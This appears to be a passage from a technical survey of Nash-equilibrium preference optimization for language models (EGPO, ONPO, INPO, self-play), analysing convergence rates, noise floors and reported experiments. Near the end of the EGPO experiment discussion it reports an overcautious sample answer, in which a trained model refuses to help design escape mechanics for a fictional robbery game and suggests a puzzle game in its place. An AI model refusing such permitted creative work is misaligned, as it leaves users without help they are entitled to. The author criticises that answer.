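A lopsided cycle shows how loose they are. Suppose judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.6, y₂ to y₃ with probability 0.6, and y₃ to y₁ with probability 0.51. The Nash policy plays y₁ and y₃ 47.6% of the time each and y₂ 4.8% of the time. At η = 0.8, the KL divergence near this policy falls by about 0.03% per round, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 15,000 rounds. Leaving out unspecified constants, the theorem's rate is 0.00002% per round, and its burn-in is about 10¹⁰ rounds. (Little is at stake in this game, since even the uniform policy has a duality gap of only 0.06.)

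For small steps and a unique Nash policy, Lazarsfeld and colleagues bound the progress per round by the square of the smallest probability in the current policy. After the burn-in, that square is of order ε². This suggests that part of the looseness comes from the ε³ in the rate, which appears too pessimistic by a factor of about 1/ε.

### Which games satisfy the full-support assumption

A small change in one win rate can break the assumption. If y₁ beats y₃ 51% of the time in the lopsided cycle instead of 49%, then y₁ beats both other responses and the only Nash policy always plays y₁.

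More generally, the assumption fails whenever one response beats all the others by majority, as happens under any Bradley–Terry preferences with a single best response. It also fails if any response is strictly dominated, meaning that some other response does better against every opponent. A Nash policy cannot play a dominated response, because the better response would beat the policy more than half the time. A language model's possible outputs include blank and garbled text, which almost any sensible answer presumably dominates. The assumption is therefore implausible for the full set of responses, though it might hold for a short list of good candidates.

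Even without dominated responses, the assumption usually fails when the number of responses is even. It requires a policy with Aπ* = 0, so A must be singular. A skew-symmetric matrix of even size is singular only by coincidence. With four responses, if m_ij is the amount by which response i's win rate against response j exceeds 1/2, the margins must satisfy

m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0

exactly, and real win rates almost never will.

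With an odd number of responses, A is always singular, but the solution of Av = 0 must also have entries of the same sign to be a policy. If the margins are independent, have continuous distributions and are equally likely to be positive or negative, then every sign pattern of v is equally likely. This is because flipping the sign of every margin between a member of a given set of responses and a nonmember produces an equally likely game, whose solution is v with the signs of that set's entries reversed. The probability that all entries agree in sign is therefore 1/2^(|Y|−1), which is 1/4 for three responses, 1/256 for nine and about 10⁻³⁰ for 101. The random ten-response games that Zhou and colleagues used to test EGPO violate the assumption with probability one.

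### Convergence without full support

A game that violates the assumption may still be easy to solve. In the earlier two-response game, where judges prefer *a* to *b* with probability 0.6, the log-odds of *a* over *b* grow by 0.1η per round regardless of the current policy. With η = 0.8 and a uniform initial policy, the duality gap falls below 0.01 after 37 rounds.

The altered lopsided cycle, in which y₁ beats everything, also converges faster than the original. Near the Nash policy, the probability of y₃ relative to y₁ decays at a rate of 0.01η per round, so the KL divergence falls a hundredfold in about 580 rounds, compared with 15,000 when all three responses have positive probability under the Nash policy. A losing response decays at a rate proportional to η, whereas the look-ahead correction to a cycle is only proportional to η². The full-support assumption therefore excludes many of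 the easiest games and keeps those in which plain self-play never gets closer to the Nash policy.

Other theorems cover many of the excluded games. If win rates are independent and continuously distributed, the Nash policy is unique with probability one, although Chen and colleagues motivate their result by saying that preference matrices typically have infinitely many Nash policies. The argument that led to Aπ* = 0, applied to the responses that Nash policies play, shows that a game can have several Nash policies only if A is singular when restricted to some even-sized group of responses. Such a singularity has probability zero for these win rates, so the theorem of Wei and colleagues applies, though with its exponential constants.

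Exact ties can produce multiple Nash policies. If judges cannot tell two paraphrases of a good answer apart, which is plausible for text, a Nash policy can divide probability between them in any proportion. A game with both interchangeable good answers and dominated bad ones has neither a unique Nash policy nor one with full support. Orabona's theorem still guarantees convergence for such games, but it gives no rate.

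In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove a geometric rate for both extragradient and the optimistic update that holds from the first round, without a burn-in or a uniqueness condition. The result covers games in which a weighted sum of the gains from all single-player deviations is always zero, including every two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium. The limit is again the equilibrium closest to the start. To prove the rate, they compare each update with the proximal step it approximates and show that the approximation error is smaller than the proximal step's progress.

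This guarantee also covers extragradient with softmax policies and no penalty, a case that EGPO's analysis does not cover. But the guarantee holds only for step sizes of at most 1/880. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimistic update would need about 86 million rounds at that step size to shrink a small deviation to 1% of its initial size, compared with about 160 at η = 0.8.

| Last-iterate result for the optimistic update | Condition on the Nash policy | Step size in a preference game | Rate |
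|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Some Nash policy has full support | Below 1 | Geometric after a burn-in, constants polynomial in 1/ε |
| Lazarsfeld and colleagues, on harmonic games | Some Nash policy has full support | At most 1/880 | Geometric from the first round, constant depends on the game and the start |
| Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS version | Unique | At most 1/8 | Geometric |
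| Orabona | None | Below 2/3 | None |

### No rate holds for every game

All the geometric rates above depend on the game, which is unavoidable for this algorithm. For every number of rounds T, there is a two-by-two zero-sum game in which the duality gap of the last iterate is still above a fixed constant after T rounds. Lazarsfeld and colleagues credit this lower bound to *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024). The bound is compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues because the game in the lower bound depends on T. In any fixed game with full support, convergence eventually becomes geometric, but no single number of rounds is enough to bring the gap below the constant in all games.

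The two players in those games have different roles, so the result does not immediately apply to preference games. It cannot apply when there are only two responses, because the gap after T rounds from a uniform start is then 2m/(1 + exp(mηT)), where m is the margin between the two responses. This gap is at most 0.56/(ηT) for every m.

However, four responses are enough. Given a two-by-two game with payoffs M between −1 and 1, let each response be a pair (i, j), meaning "play row i as the first player and column j as the second". Let the margin of (i, j) over (i′, j′) be (M_ij′ − M_i′j)/4. This is a valid preference game. Each margin is a sum of separate terms for i and j, so a policy that starts by choosing the row and the column independently continues to do so. Self-play in the preference game with step size 4η then reproduces the original two-player run with step size η. The slow examples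 therefore also apply to preference games with four responses, with half the original duality gap.

Convergence is slow because each logit sums all past win rates, so a response that has lost for a long time builds up a large deficit D. If it later starts to beat the current policy by a margin m, it still needs about D/(ηm) rounds to catch up. During those rounds the policy barely changes, and its duality gap stays near 2m. A Euclidean update with projection avoids this because a probability stops at zero, so the deficit stops growing. EGPO avoids it by multiplying by a factor of 1 − ηβ, which gradually erases old win rates.

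Large deficits occur when the Nash policy is close to the boundary. Lazarsfeld and colleagues ran the algorithm for 1,500 rounds at η = 0.2 on two small games. It converged much more slowly when the equilibrium probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 than when they were equal.

Their convergence rate contains a factor exponential in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest equilibrium probability, and they prove a lower bound with the same dependence. These results need not conflict with the polynomial constants of Chen and colleagues. The lower bound, like the one from 2024, fixes the number of rounds first and then chooses a game that is slow for that long. It does not determine what happens later in the same game. The upper bound assumes that the policy could be at its most extreme point in every round. There, the rarest response may have a probability exponentially small in 1/δ, but its logit deficit is only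 proportional to 1/δ, and logits recover at a steady pace. The slow phase can therefore end after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/δ, as in the marginal case above.

### Ways around the slow games

An earlier policy in the run may be good even if the last one is not. For two-by-two games with a full-support equilibrium and a uniform start, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the smallest duality gap in the first T rounds is at most of order √(log T / T), regardless of the game. The previous bound was of order T^(−1/6). They conjecture that the new rate also holds in larger games. Using this result to choose a policy would require measuring each checkpoint's duality gap, which for a language model means searching for the strongest opponent to each checkpoint.

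The guarantee concerns only win rates. In some games, every policy in the first T rounds is far from the equilibrium in KL divergence and total variation, even though one of them has a small duality gap. A developer who only wants a policy that is hard to beat may not care how far it is from the equilibrium.

Averaging also avoids the problem, since the 1/T bound for ONPO's mixture holds in every game. The conversion by Cai, Luo and colleagues, which turns such an average into a last iterate, requires win rates to be linear in the opponent's policy, and preference games satisfy this. If π̄⁽ᵗ⁾ is the average of the first t policies, then

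Aπ⁽ᵗ⁾ = t Aπ̄⁽ᵗ⁾ − (t − 1) Aπ̄⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾,

so players who only ever play the averages can still recover the win rates that the original algorithm needs.

The guarantee holds in every round, so one doesn't have to fix the length of the run in advance. Cai, Luo and colleagues stress this property because a last-iterate guarantee for a single preset round T is trivial. One can run any algorithm with a convergent average for T − 1 rounds and play that average in round T. EGPO's guarantee for the original game also requires choosing β in advance, based on the target gap. Shrinking the penalty during the run removes this requirement, but the best rate that Cai, Luo and colleagues cite for such a schedule is only about T^(−1/4).

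### Simulations with 10 and 100 responses

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on random preference matrices, with ten responses for tabular policies and 100 for a small neural network. They built most of the matrices to have at least one full-support Nash policy, by drawing m random positive vectors and constructing a skew-symmetric matrix that sends each to zero. The baselines included plain and penalized mirror descent, EGPO, SPPO, ONPO and the algorithm from *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. The penalized methods used β = 0.001.

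With tabular policies, the duality gap of optimistic multiplicative weights fell geometrically on every matrix, including some with m = 0, which have no built-in Nash policy. With ten responses, such matrices almost surely violate the full-support assumption, so the algorithm also converged where the theorem does not apply. It also beat the baselines with the neural network, but Chen and colleagues do not claim a geometric rate in that case.

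The penalized methods stalled at a level set by β. This follows from the equilibrium equation of the regularized game, which gives the exact bias of the regularized equilibrium:

DualGap(π*_β) = 2β · (max_y log(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π*_β‖π_ref)).

With a uniform reference and β = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.0014 if the most likely response has twice its uniform probability. The floor is easy to see because the plots of Chen and colleagues go down to 10⁻⁶, but a gap of 0.0014 means only that the best opponent wins 50.07% of the time. A smaller β would have lowered the floor. The simulations confirm that the bias exists but do not show that it matters in practice.

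ONPO did not converge in these tests, even though its exact update is the same as that of the best-performing algorithm, so the failure must come from the implementation. Chen and colleagues approximated each of ONPO's inner minimizations with at most ten gradient steps and used η = 0.01, chosen by hyperparameter search. The exact minimizer has a closed form for a tabular policy, so these runs test nested optimization and provide little evidence about ONPO's update rule.

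The comparison with EGPO is fairer because Chen and colleagues tuned each method's step size separately. If the learning rates they list are the optimizer's, they correspond to η = 3.6 for optimistic multiplicative weights and η = 4 for EGPO in the tabular tests.

A step size of 3.6 is well above the theorem's limit of 1. It would also be unstable in rock-paper-scissors, where the optimistic update stops contracting at η = 2. The larger step probably works in these runs because the probability is spread over ten responses, so play rotates more slowly. Because the runs do not meet the theorem's conditions, they support the algorithm more than the theorem.

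The neural policy was a three-layer network with ten units per hidden layer. It took no prompt as input and chose among 100 responses. Chen and colleagues did not test the algorithm on a language model because they lacked the computing resources.

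## Running extragradient on a neural network

Chen and colleagues tested only on a small network, but Zhou and colleagues used EGPO to train a language model with two billion parameters. A language model's weights determine the probabilities of all responses together, so there is no table of logits to update. Because training changes the weights by following the gradient of a loss, EGPO needs a loss whose gradient reproduces the tabular update.

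### A loss whose gradient is the update

Zhou and colleagues adapt the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023. Take a pair of responses y and y′ and an opponent with policy μ. The loss is the average over pairs of

( log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − ((Pμ)_y − (Pμ)_y′)/β )².

The loss is smallest when the log-odds of y over y′ exceed their value under the reference policy by the difference in win rates divided by β. If y wins 60% of the time against the opponent and y′ wins 50%, then with β = 0.1 the log-odds should be 1 higher than under the reference policy. When the opponent is the policy itself, this condition is the equilibrium equation of the regularized game, so the loss is zero at that equilibrium.

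For a tabular softmax policy, log-odds are differences of logits. With

v = θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β,

the loss is simply the average of (v_y − v_y′)². If both responses in a pair come from the uniform distribution, this average is twice the variance of the entries of v. Its derivative is

∂L/∂θ_y = (4/|Y|)(v_y − v̄),

where v̄ is the mean entry. A gradient step of size ηβ|Y|/4 therefore changes the logits to

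(1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηPμ,

up to a constant that does not affect the policy. With the current policy as the opponent, this is EGPO's half step. With the trial policy as the opponent, it is the full step.

We have to treat the opponent as fixed when we differentiate, even if it is the current policy. Otherwise the gradient would include a term for how the win rates change with the policy, and we would be running a different algorithm, one that reduces the squared error in the equilibrium equation.

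As in ONPO's loss, noisy judgments can replace the unknown win rates. Zhou and colleagues draw one response y″ from the opponent, have the judge compare it with y and with y′, and use the difference between the two outcomes as the estimate of the difference in win rates. The gradient is still correct on average, but a single target can be far off. With β = 0.1 and a judge that only picks winners, the target is −10, 0 or 10, even when the correct value is 1.

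The same loss also works without a penalty. Chen and colleagues use the current policy as the reference and set β to 1, so θ − θ_ref is zero. The gradient then contains only the win rates, and one gradient step of the right size is the optimistic update.

### One round of training

A round of EGPO on a language model has the following steps:

1. For each prompt, sample a pair of responses y and y′, and sample an opponent's response y″ from the current model.
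2. Have the judge compare y with y″ and y′ with y″.
3. Save the weights and take a gradient step on the loss. The result is the trial model.
4. Sample a new opponent's response from the trial model.
5. Have the judge compare it with each response in a pair.
6. Restore the saved weights.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss at the restored weights, using the new judgments, and take the real step.

The second half should use new pairs. The convergence theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero given the trial policy, and reusing the first pairs would violate this assumption because the trial model depends on them.

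The trial model influences the real step only through the responses it generates, as in the predictive update. Ready-made extragradient optimizers, such as ExtraSGD and ExtraAdam from the library Cooper (2025), compute the whole gradient at the trial point. If applied to the IPO loss, they would also evaluate the policy's log-odds at the trial weights, as Mirror Prox does. The two approaches differ little when ηβ is small.

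### The error that nested optimization leaves

INPO, ONPO and most other NLHF methods use nested optimization. With a neural network, gradient steps can only approximate each inner minimizer, and the next round starts from that approximation.

The effect of stopping the inner optimization early depends on how the pairs are sampled. For a tabular policy with uniformly sampled pairs, the gradient points at the minimizer, so one step of the right length solves the inner problem exactly, and stopping early is equivalent to choosing a smaller η. When the pairs come from the current policy, as in INPO and ONPO, the gradient for response y is proportional to π(y), so rare responses are updated more slowly. Ten inner steps of size 0.5 complete nearly all of the update for a response with probability 0.3, but only about 2% of it for one with probability 0.001. If that rare response is the one that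 beats the current policy, most of the useful part of the update is missing.

Three nested methods, ONPO, SPPO and the algorithm from *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, did not converge in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, and they took three to ten times as long to run as EGPO. Chen and colleagues suspect that ten inner steps were too few, but thought that more would take too much computation.

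Nested optimization has the advantage that it can take many gradient steps on the same batch of comparisons, while EGPO needs a new batch for each step. If people judge the comparisons, needing fewer of them may make up for a somewhat inaccurate update.

### Sampling uniformly from text

The factor 4/|Y| relies on pairs being sampled uniformly, but pairs sampled uniformly from all token sequences would be useless for training. Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict the response space to meaningful responses and approximate uniform sampling from it by sampling from the current model with a top-k of 10 and a temperature of 2. At each position, this keeps only the ten most likely tokens, takes the square root of their probabilities, and renormalizes.

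This is still far from uniform. Suppose that at every position one token has a probability of 90% and nine others share the remaining 10% equally. At temperature 2, the most likely token gets 50% and each of the others gets 5.6%. Over 64 tokens, the longest response the experiment allows, the most likely sequence is then about 10⁶¹ times as probable as the least likely one.

For pairs drawn independently from any distribution s, the gradient for response y becomes

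4 s(y) (v_y − Σ s(y′) v_y′).

If s gives every response some probability, this is zero only when all entries of v are equal, so the equilibrium stays the same. However, each response now moves at a speed proportional to its sampling probability, and the update is no longer exactly equivalent to EGPO.

The baseline Online IPO 2 uses the same kind of loss but draws its pairs from the current policy. In the tabular simulations by Zhou and colleagues, it failed to converge geometrically even with exact gradients, while plain self-play with uniformly sampled pairs did converge geometrically at larger β. Sampling at temperature 2 should therefore help because it flattens the distribution, although nobody has measured how closely it approximates uniform sampling in a language model.

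### Shared weights

In a tabular policy, an update can change one response's logit without changing the others. In a neural network, an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses. Training on sampled text depends on this effect, because almost all possible responses are never sampled, but the effect also changes the dynamics of the game.

For a small step, the network turns an intended change u in the logits into Ku, where K = JJᵀ and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. For a tabular policy, K is the identity matrix. The entry K_yy′ measures how strongly a step meant for response y′ changes the logit of response y.

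In the lopsided cycle from the previous section, the Nash policy rarely plays y₂. Suppose that raising the logit of y₂ by 1 also raises that of y₃ by 0.5, and vice versa. Without a penalty and at η = 0.8, small deviations from the Nash policy then grow by about 0.6% per round, with or without the look-ahead step. Smaller steps do not help, because the coupling pushes the policy away from the Nash policy in proportion to η, while the look-ahead correction is only proportional to η². If y₁ and y₂ are coupled instead, the coupling pushes the policy towards the Nash policy, and even plain self-play converges.

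A penalty can restore convergence in the bad case. With β = 0.1 and the Nash policy as the reference, the deviations shrink again. The example holds K fixed, but in a real network K changes during training. Nobody knows which kind of coupling is typical of language models.

### What Adam does to the look-ahead

Zhou and colleagues train with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so multiplying the loss by a constant barely changes the update. The factor |Y|/4 from the derivation therefore has almost no effect, which is convenient because nobody can count the meaningful responses to a prompt. For the same reason, the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ does not correspond to any particular η in the theorem.

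Adam's momentum is a more serious problem for extragradient. Each update uses a weighted average of past gradients. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, which Zhou and colleagues also use, the weighted average age of those gradients is nine updates, while a look-ahead step covers only one.

In the rock-paper-scissors example without a penalty, for small steps, plain self-play increases a deviation by a fraction κ²/2 per round, where κ = η/√12 as before, and extragradient reduces it by the same fraction. With momentum of 0.9 on the real steps, plain self-play increases the deviation by about 9.5κ² per round and extragradient by about 8.5κ². If the trial gradients also enter the average, the increase under extragradient falls to about 4.2κ², but the policy still spirals outwards.

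A penalty again makes convergence possible, for η below roughly 1.4β if only the real gradients enter the average. But the convergence then comes almost entirely from the penalty, since plain self-play converges for almost the same step sizes. This calculation leaves out Adam's rescaling, so it only roughly applies to the language-model runs. Testing EGPO without momentum would show whether the problem occurs in practice.

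### The language-model experiment

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, to predict which of two responses people prefer, and treated its predictions as the true preference matrix. A second copy, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data, was both the reference and the starting policy. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. They trained with each method for ten epochs with β = 0.1, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

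To evaluate a checkpoint, Zhou and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 100 test prompts, and the preference model compared them with responses from another model. For each method, they picked the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference, then compared the selected checkpoints with each other. In the table, plain self-play is EGPO without the second step, and MPO is the algorithm from *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. Nash-MD-PG replaces Nash-MD's exact update with a policy gradient step.

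| Method | Epoch 1 (%) | Epoch 2 (%) | Epoch 4 (%) | Epoch 8 (%) | Epoch 10 (%) | Best two (%) | EGPO's win rate against the best two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 62.5 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 77.4, 76.9 | – |
| Nash-MD | 56.7 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.9, 72.8 | 53.3–56.0 |
| Plain self-play | 55.5 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 70.7 | 72.8, 71.8 | 56.4–57.9 |
| MPO | 57.7 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 70.2 | 66.3 | 71.9, 70.2 | 50.6–53.1 |
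| Online IPO 2 | 54.7 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 65.2 | 66.8, 66.3 | 64.8–66.2 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 53.3 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 55.2, 55.1 | 73.6–74.2 |

EGPO comes first in every comparison. From the fifth epoch on, its worst checkpoint won 74.9% of the time against the reference, more than the best checkpoint of any other method, so picking the best checkpoints does not explain its lead over Nash-MD and plain self-play. The choice of checkpoint matters more for MPO, which stayed below 59% for six epochs, jumped to 71.9% in the seventh and then declined. EGPO's final policy leads MPO's by almost nine points.

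The head-to-head lead over MPO is much less certain. Each win rate is an average over 1,000 comparisons. If these were independent wins and losses, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so a win rate between 50.6% and 53.1% is within two standard errors of a tie. Responses to the same prompt are probably similar, which would increase the error. Averaging the preference model's probabilities instead of counting wins would reduce it. Zhou and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or repeat the runs with different random seeds.

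They also take the comparison of Nash-MD with Nash-MD-PG as evidence against nested optimization, but the two methods differ in several other ways. Nash-MD sampled its pairs at temperature 2, while Nash-MD-PG sampled at temperature 1 and used a separate implementation. In a table, the expected update of Nash-MD-PG has the same form as that of Online IPO 2, with a slightly different opponent. Online IPO 2 still did over ten points better, so noise or tuning must account for much of Nash-MD-PG's poor result.

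### Where EGPO's lead comes from

The paper specifies ten epochs and a batch size of 64 for every method, but does not say whether every method computes the same number of gradients per epoch. Its conclusion says that EGPO "effectively uses two consecutive iterations to update the policy once", which suggests that EGPO may compute twice as many.

In that case, EGPO should be compared with plain self-play run for twice as many epochs. EGPO then scores 62.5% to self-play's 63.3% after one epoch of EGPO, 70.3% to 68.0% after two, 75.7% to 71.8% after four and 76.9% to 70.7% after five. EGPO loses its early lead but still finishes ahead.

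That early lead is too large for the look-ahead step to explain. Compared with plain self-play, EGPO adds η(Pπ⁽ᵗ⁺¹ᐟ²⁾ − Pπ⁽ᵗ⁾) to the logits in round t. Early in a run, each trial policy is close to the next policy, so these additions nearly cancel from round to round. Their sum is about ηP(π⁽ᵀ⁾ − π⁽⁰⁾), which changes no logit by more than η, and a single round of plain self-play can change the logits by as much. The two methods diverge only after play has had time to cycle. Yet EGPO was seven points ahead after the first epoch, and one round is a small part of an epoch, since the learning rate alone takes 1,000 steps to warm up.

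One possible explanation is that the trial steps also advance the optimizer's averages and warm-up schedule, so EGPO reaches larger steps sooner. Training plain self-play with a faster warm-up or a higher learning rate would test this.

The later difference is harder to explain by speed. Plain self-play stopped improving after the sixth epoch, about four points below EGPO's level. In the tabular setting, both methods have the same regularized equilibrium, so they would have the same win rate against the reference if both had converged. Either at least one method did not reach that equilibrium, or the network's shared weights led them to different policies. We cannot tell from the win rates which policy is closer to equilibrium, because a policy can beat the reference more often by moving farther from it than the penalty warrants, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the KL divergence from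 the reference.

It is also unclear how much cycling the look-ahead had to correct. Zhou and colleagues call the preferences non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD head to head but does worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Still, if we look only at which method wins most comparisons in each pairing, the results all fit a single ranking: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, plain self-play, Online IPO 2, Nash-MD-PG and then the reference. Even if every response had a fixed score, MPO could narrowly beat Nash-MD most of the time and still lose to the reference more often than Nash-MD does, because of a few very bad answers. There may be cycles between individual responses that these averages don't show, but the experiment does not demonstrate any.

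The preference model that defined the game in training also selected the checkpoints and scored the final comparisons. This is reasonable for a test of optimization, where the aim is to do well in that game. But the results do not show that people would prefer EGPO's answers, because a policy that exploits the preference model's mistakes would also score well.

One sample response gives some reason for caution. Asked how to design the escape methods in a game about robbing a convenience store, the EGPO model answers that this would be a crime with serious legal consequences and suggests designing a puzzle game instead. Zhou and colleagues present such answers as a strength because they explain the harm and offer a safe alternative, but a game designer would probably find this one useless.

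## What survives noise and function approximation

The guarantees for EGPO so far assume exact win rates and a separate logit for every response. In practice, win rates are estimated from a limited number of comparisons, and the policy is a neural network. With noisy win rates, EGPO still approaches the regularized equilibrium at the same geometric rate, but only until the error reaches a floor. For neural networks, convergence proofs need further assumptions, and the analysis by Tiapkin and colleagues covers a method stabilized by a second penalty instead of a look-ahead step.

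### The error floor of EGPO

Zhou and colleagues model noise by adding a random error to every win rate in both steps of a round. The errors average to zero given the policy, and σ² limits their variance. After T rounds,

E[KL(π*_β‖π⁽ᵀ⁾)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π*_β‖π⁽⁰⁾) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

The first term on the right is the bound for exact gradients, and the second is the floor. The regularized duality gap has a floor of

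(8|Y|²/β² + 16/(ηβ)) · σ² log(3|Y|).

Suppose the judge compares each response with n random responses from the opponent, so that σ² = 1/(4n). With ten responses and β = 0.1, the KL floor is 34/n. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 3,400 comparisons per response in each of the two steps of every round. Under the bound, a duality gap floor of 0.01 requires about 7 million comparisons per response in each step.

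The floor conflicts with the recipe for removing the regularization bias, because that recipe requires a small β. For 1,000 responses and a target gap of 0.05 in the original game, it sets β = 0.0018. The bias uses half of that target, so the floor has to stay below 0.025. The duality gap bound requires 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons per response in each step to achieve this. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL bound reduces the number to about 14 million, which is still far too many to be practical.

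Zhou and colleagues state their guarantee for the original game only under exact gradients. Extending it to noisy gradients would require σ² to shrink roughly in proportion to the cube of the target gap, for example through larger batches of comparisons.

### Smaller steps instead of larger batches

The KL floor does not depend on η, which is surprising because smaller steps average the noise over more rounds. The bound turns out to be loose here. With noise, the identity behind the proof gains one term that averages to zero. Otherwise, the noise enters only through the squared error in the logits, which is proportional to η²σ². Each round therefore adds at most about 4η²σ² log(6|Y|) to the KL divergence and removes a fraction ηβ of it, which gives a floor of

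4ησ² log(6|Y|)/β.

In the example with ten responses, about 200 comparisons per response, instead of 3,400, are then enough at the largest step size the theorem permits. Larger batches and smaller steps are interchangeable in this bound, so a single comparison per response also works if the step is 200 times smaller, but the run takes 200 times as many rounds.

Without a penalty, smaller steps do not reduce the error caused by noise. Near the equilibrium of the unpenalized rock-paper-scissors game, extragradient reduces the squared deviation by a fraction η²/12 per round, while the noise adds an amount that is also proportional to η². The two effects balance at a squared deviation that does not depend on η. With 100 comparisons per response, the logits fluctuate at a typical distance of 0.24 from equilibrium.

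The remedy is to make the trial step longer than the real step. With a trial step of size γ and a real step of size η, each round removes a fraction (2ηγ − η²)/12 of the squared deviation, while the added noise still depends mainly on the real step. If the real step is a tenth of the trial step, the squared deviation settles at a nineteenth of its former level. Hsieh and colleagues proposed unequal steps for stochastic extragradient in 2020. EGPO uses equal steps and relies on the penalty, whose effect is proportional to η rather than η².

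### Rates from sampled payoffs

Game theorists study a harder version of this problem, in which each player sees only its own payoffs. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results for matrix games. When players observe the payoff of one sampled pair of actions per round, the best known high-probability rate for the last iterate has improved from T^(−1/8) to T^(−1/5), and no algorithm can converge faster than T^(−1/3).

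Their own rate of T^(−1/4) applies to players who choose points from general convex sets and observe the exact payoffs of those points. They stress that the rates can't be compared directly because the two kinds of feedback are too different.

Their algorithm also uses growing batches. In phase t, which lasts about t³ rounds, both players estimate their payoffs while staying close to the running average of an optimistic method's policies. After t phases, about t⁴ rounds have passed and the error is of order 1/t, so the error after T rounds is of order T^(−1/4).

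These results, including the lower bound, apply to uncoupled players, who cannot see each other's actions or coordinate. In self-play, one developer controls both players and chooses which responses to compare. With ten responses, there are 45 pairs, and about 270,000 comparisons are enough to estimate every entry of the preference matrix to within 0.025 with 95% confidence. The Nash policy of the estimated matrix then has a duality gap of at most 0.05. This method's error falls like T^(−1/2), which is faster than the lower bound allows for uncoupled players.

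The example shows that the lower bound does not apply to self-play, although nobody could compare all pairs of possible texts. A developer also has more freedom to explore, because a language model can generate bad responses during training as long as the final policy avoids them, whereas uncoupled players have to stay close to equilibrium while they learn.

### Responses that the samples miss

Zhou and colleagues' noise model assumes that every response's win rate is estimated equally accurately. When the IPO loss uses B random pairs, the variance of each estimate is roughly |Y|/(4B), so B must grow in proportion to the number of responses to keep the variance constant. Sampling from the current policy avoids wasting comparisons on gibberish, but it leads to the coverage problem that can make INPO need exponentially many comparisons when β is small.

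To remove this exponential dependence, Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which trains a second, exploratory policy to find responses on which the current policy could still be badly wrong, given the comparisons so far. Another loss term keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

ENPO also needs batches that grow each round. In round t, it adds t new pairs of responses, and the judge compares every stored response with t fresh responses from the current policy. A run of 100 rounds takes about 26 million comparisons. The guarantee covers the best policy in the run, not the last one, and finding the best one requires measuring duality gaps.

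Nan and colleagues tested a simpler version, DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three training runs per setting. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with standard deviations across runs. The original model scored 28.6%.

| Step size η | β | INPO (%) | DENPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 |
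| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

DENPO has no advantage at the smallest step size, but it remains stable at step sizes where INPO performs worse than the original model. DENPO has both an exploration term and a stabilizing term, so exploration may not be the reason. The experiment also changes η and β together, so it does not show which one makes INPO fail.

Collecting more comparisons does not correct systematic errors in the judge. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, let the opponent also choose the preference matrix from a set of matrices close to the estimated one. The guarantee for their optimistic algorithm in this larger game covers only the average iterate, at a rate of 1/√T. Letting the opponent choose the matrix also removes the symmetry that allows a single model to play both sides.

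### Self-play as a policy gradient

Tiapkin and colleagues analyze policies π_θ with general parameters θ, such as the weights of a network. Their basic method, self-play policy gradient, fixes the current policy μ as the opponent and takes one gradient step to reduce

J(θ; μ) = P(μ ≻ π_θ) + β KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

To estimate the gradient, they sample two responses y and y′ from the current policy and have the judge compare them. Let p be 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 otherwise, and let D be the log-odds of y over y′ minus their value under the reference. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

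(1/2 − p + βD) · ∇ log(π_θ(y)/π_θ(y′)).

This is also, up to a constant factor, the gradient of (D − (p − 1/2)/β)², the IPO loss for a single comparison. Self-play policy gradient is therefore the same algorithm as online IPO with both responses sampled from the current policy, a baseline that Zhou and colleagues call Online IPO 2. At β = 0.1, a comparison that y wins pushes D towards 5.

The convergence proof has to deal with the fact that J is generally not convex in θ. It makes four main assumptions:

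- A change in the parameters changes the policy, measured in ‖·‖₁, by at most G times the size of the change.
- The gradient of J changes by at most L times the change in the parameters.
- The squared gradient is at least 2m times the policy's suboptimality, which is half its regularized duality gap. This gradient-dominance condition, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, rules out points where the gradient vanishes but the policy is still poor. Tiapkin and colleagues allow a small error in the inequality for policies that the network cannot represent.
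- The penalty is strong enough that βm ≥ G².

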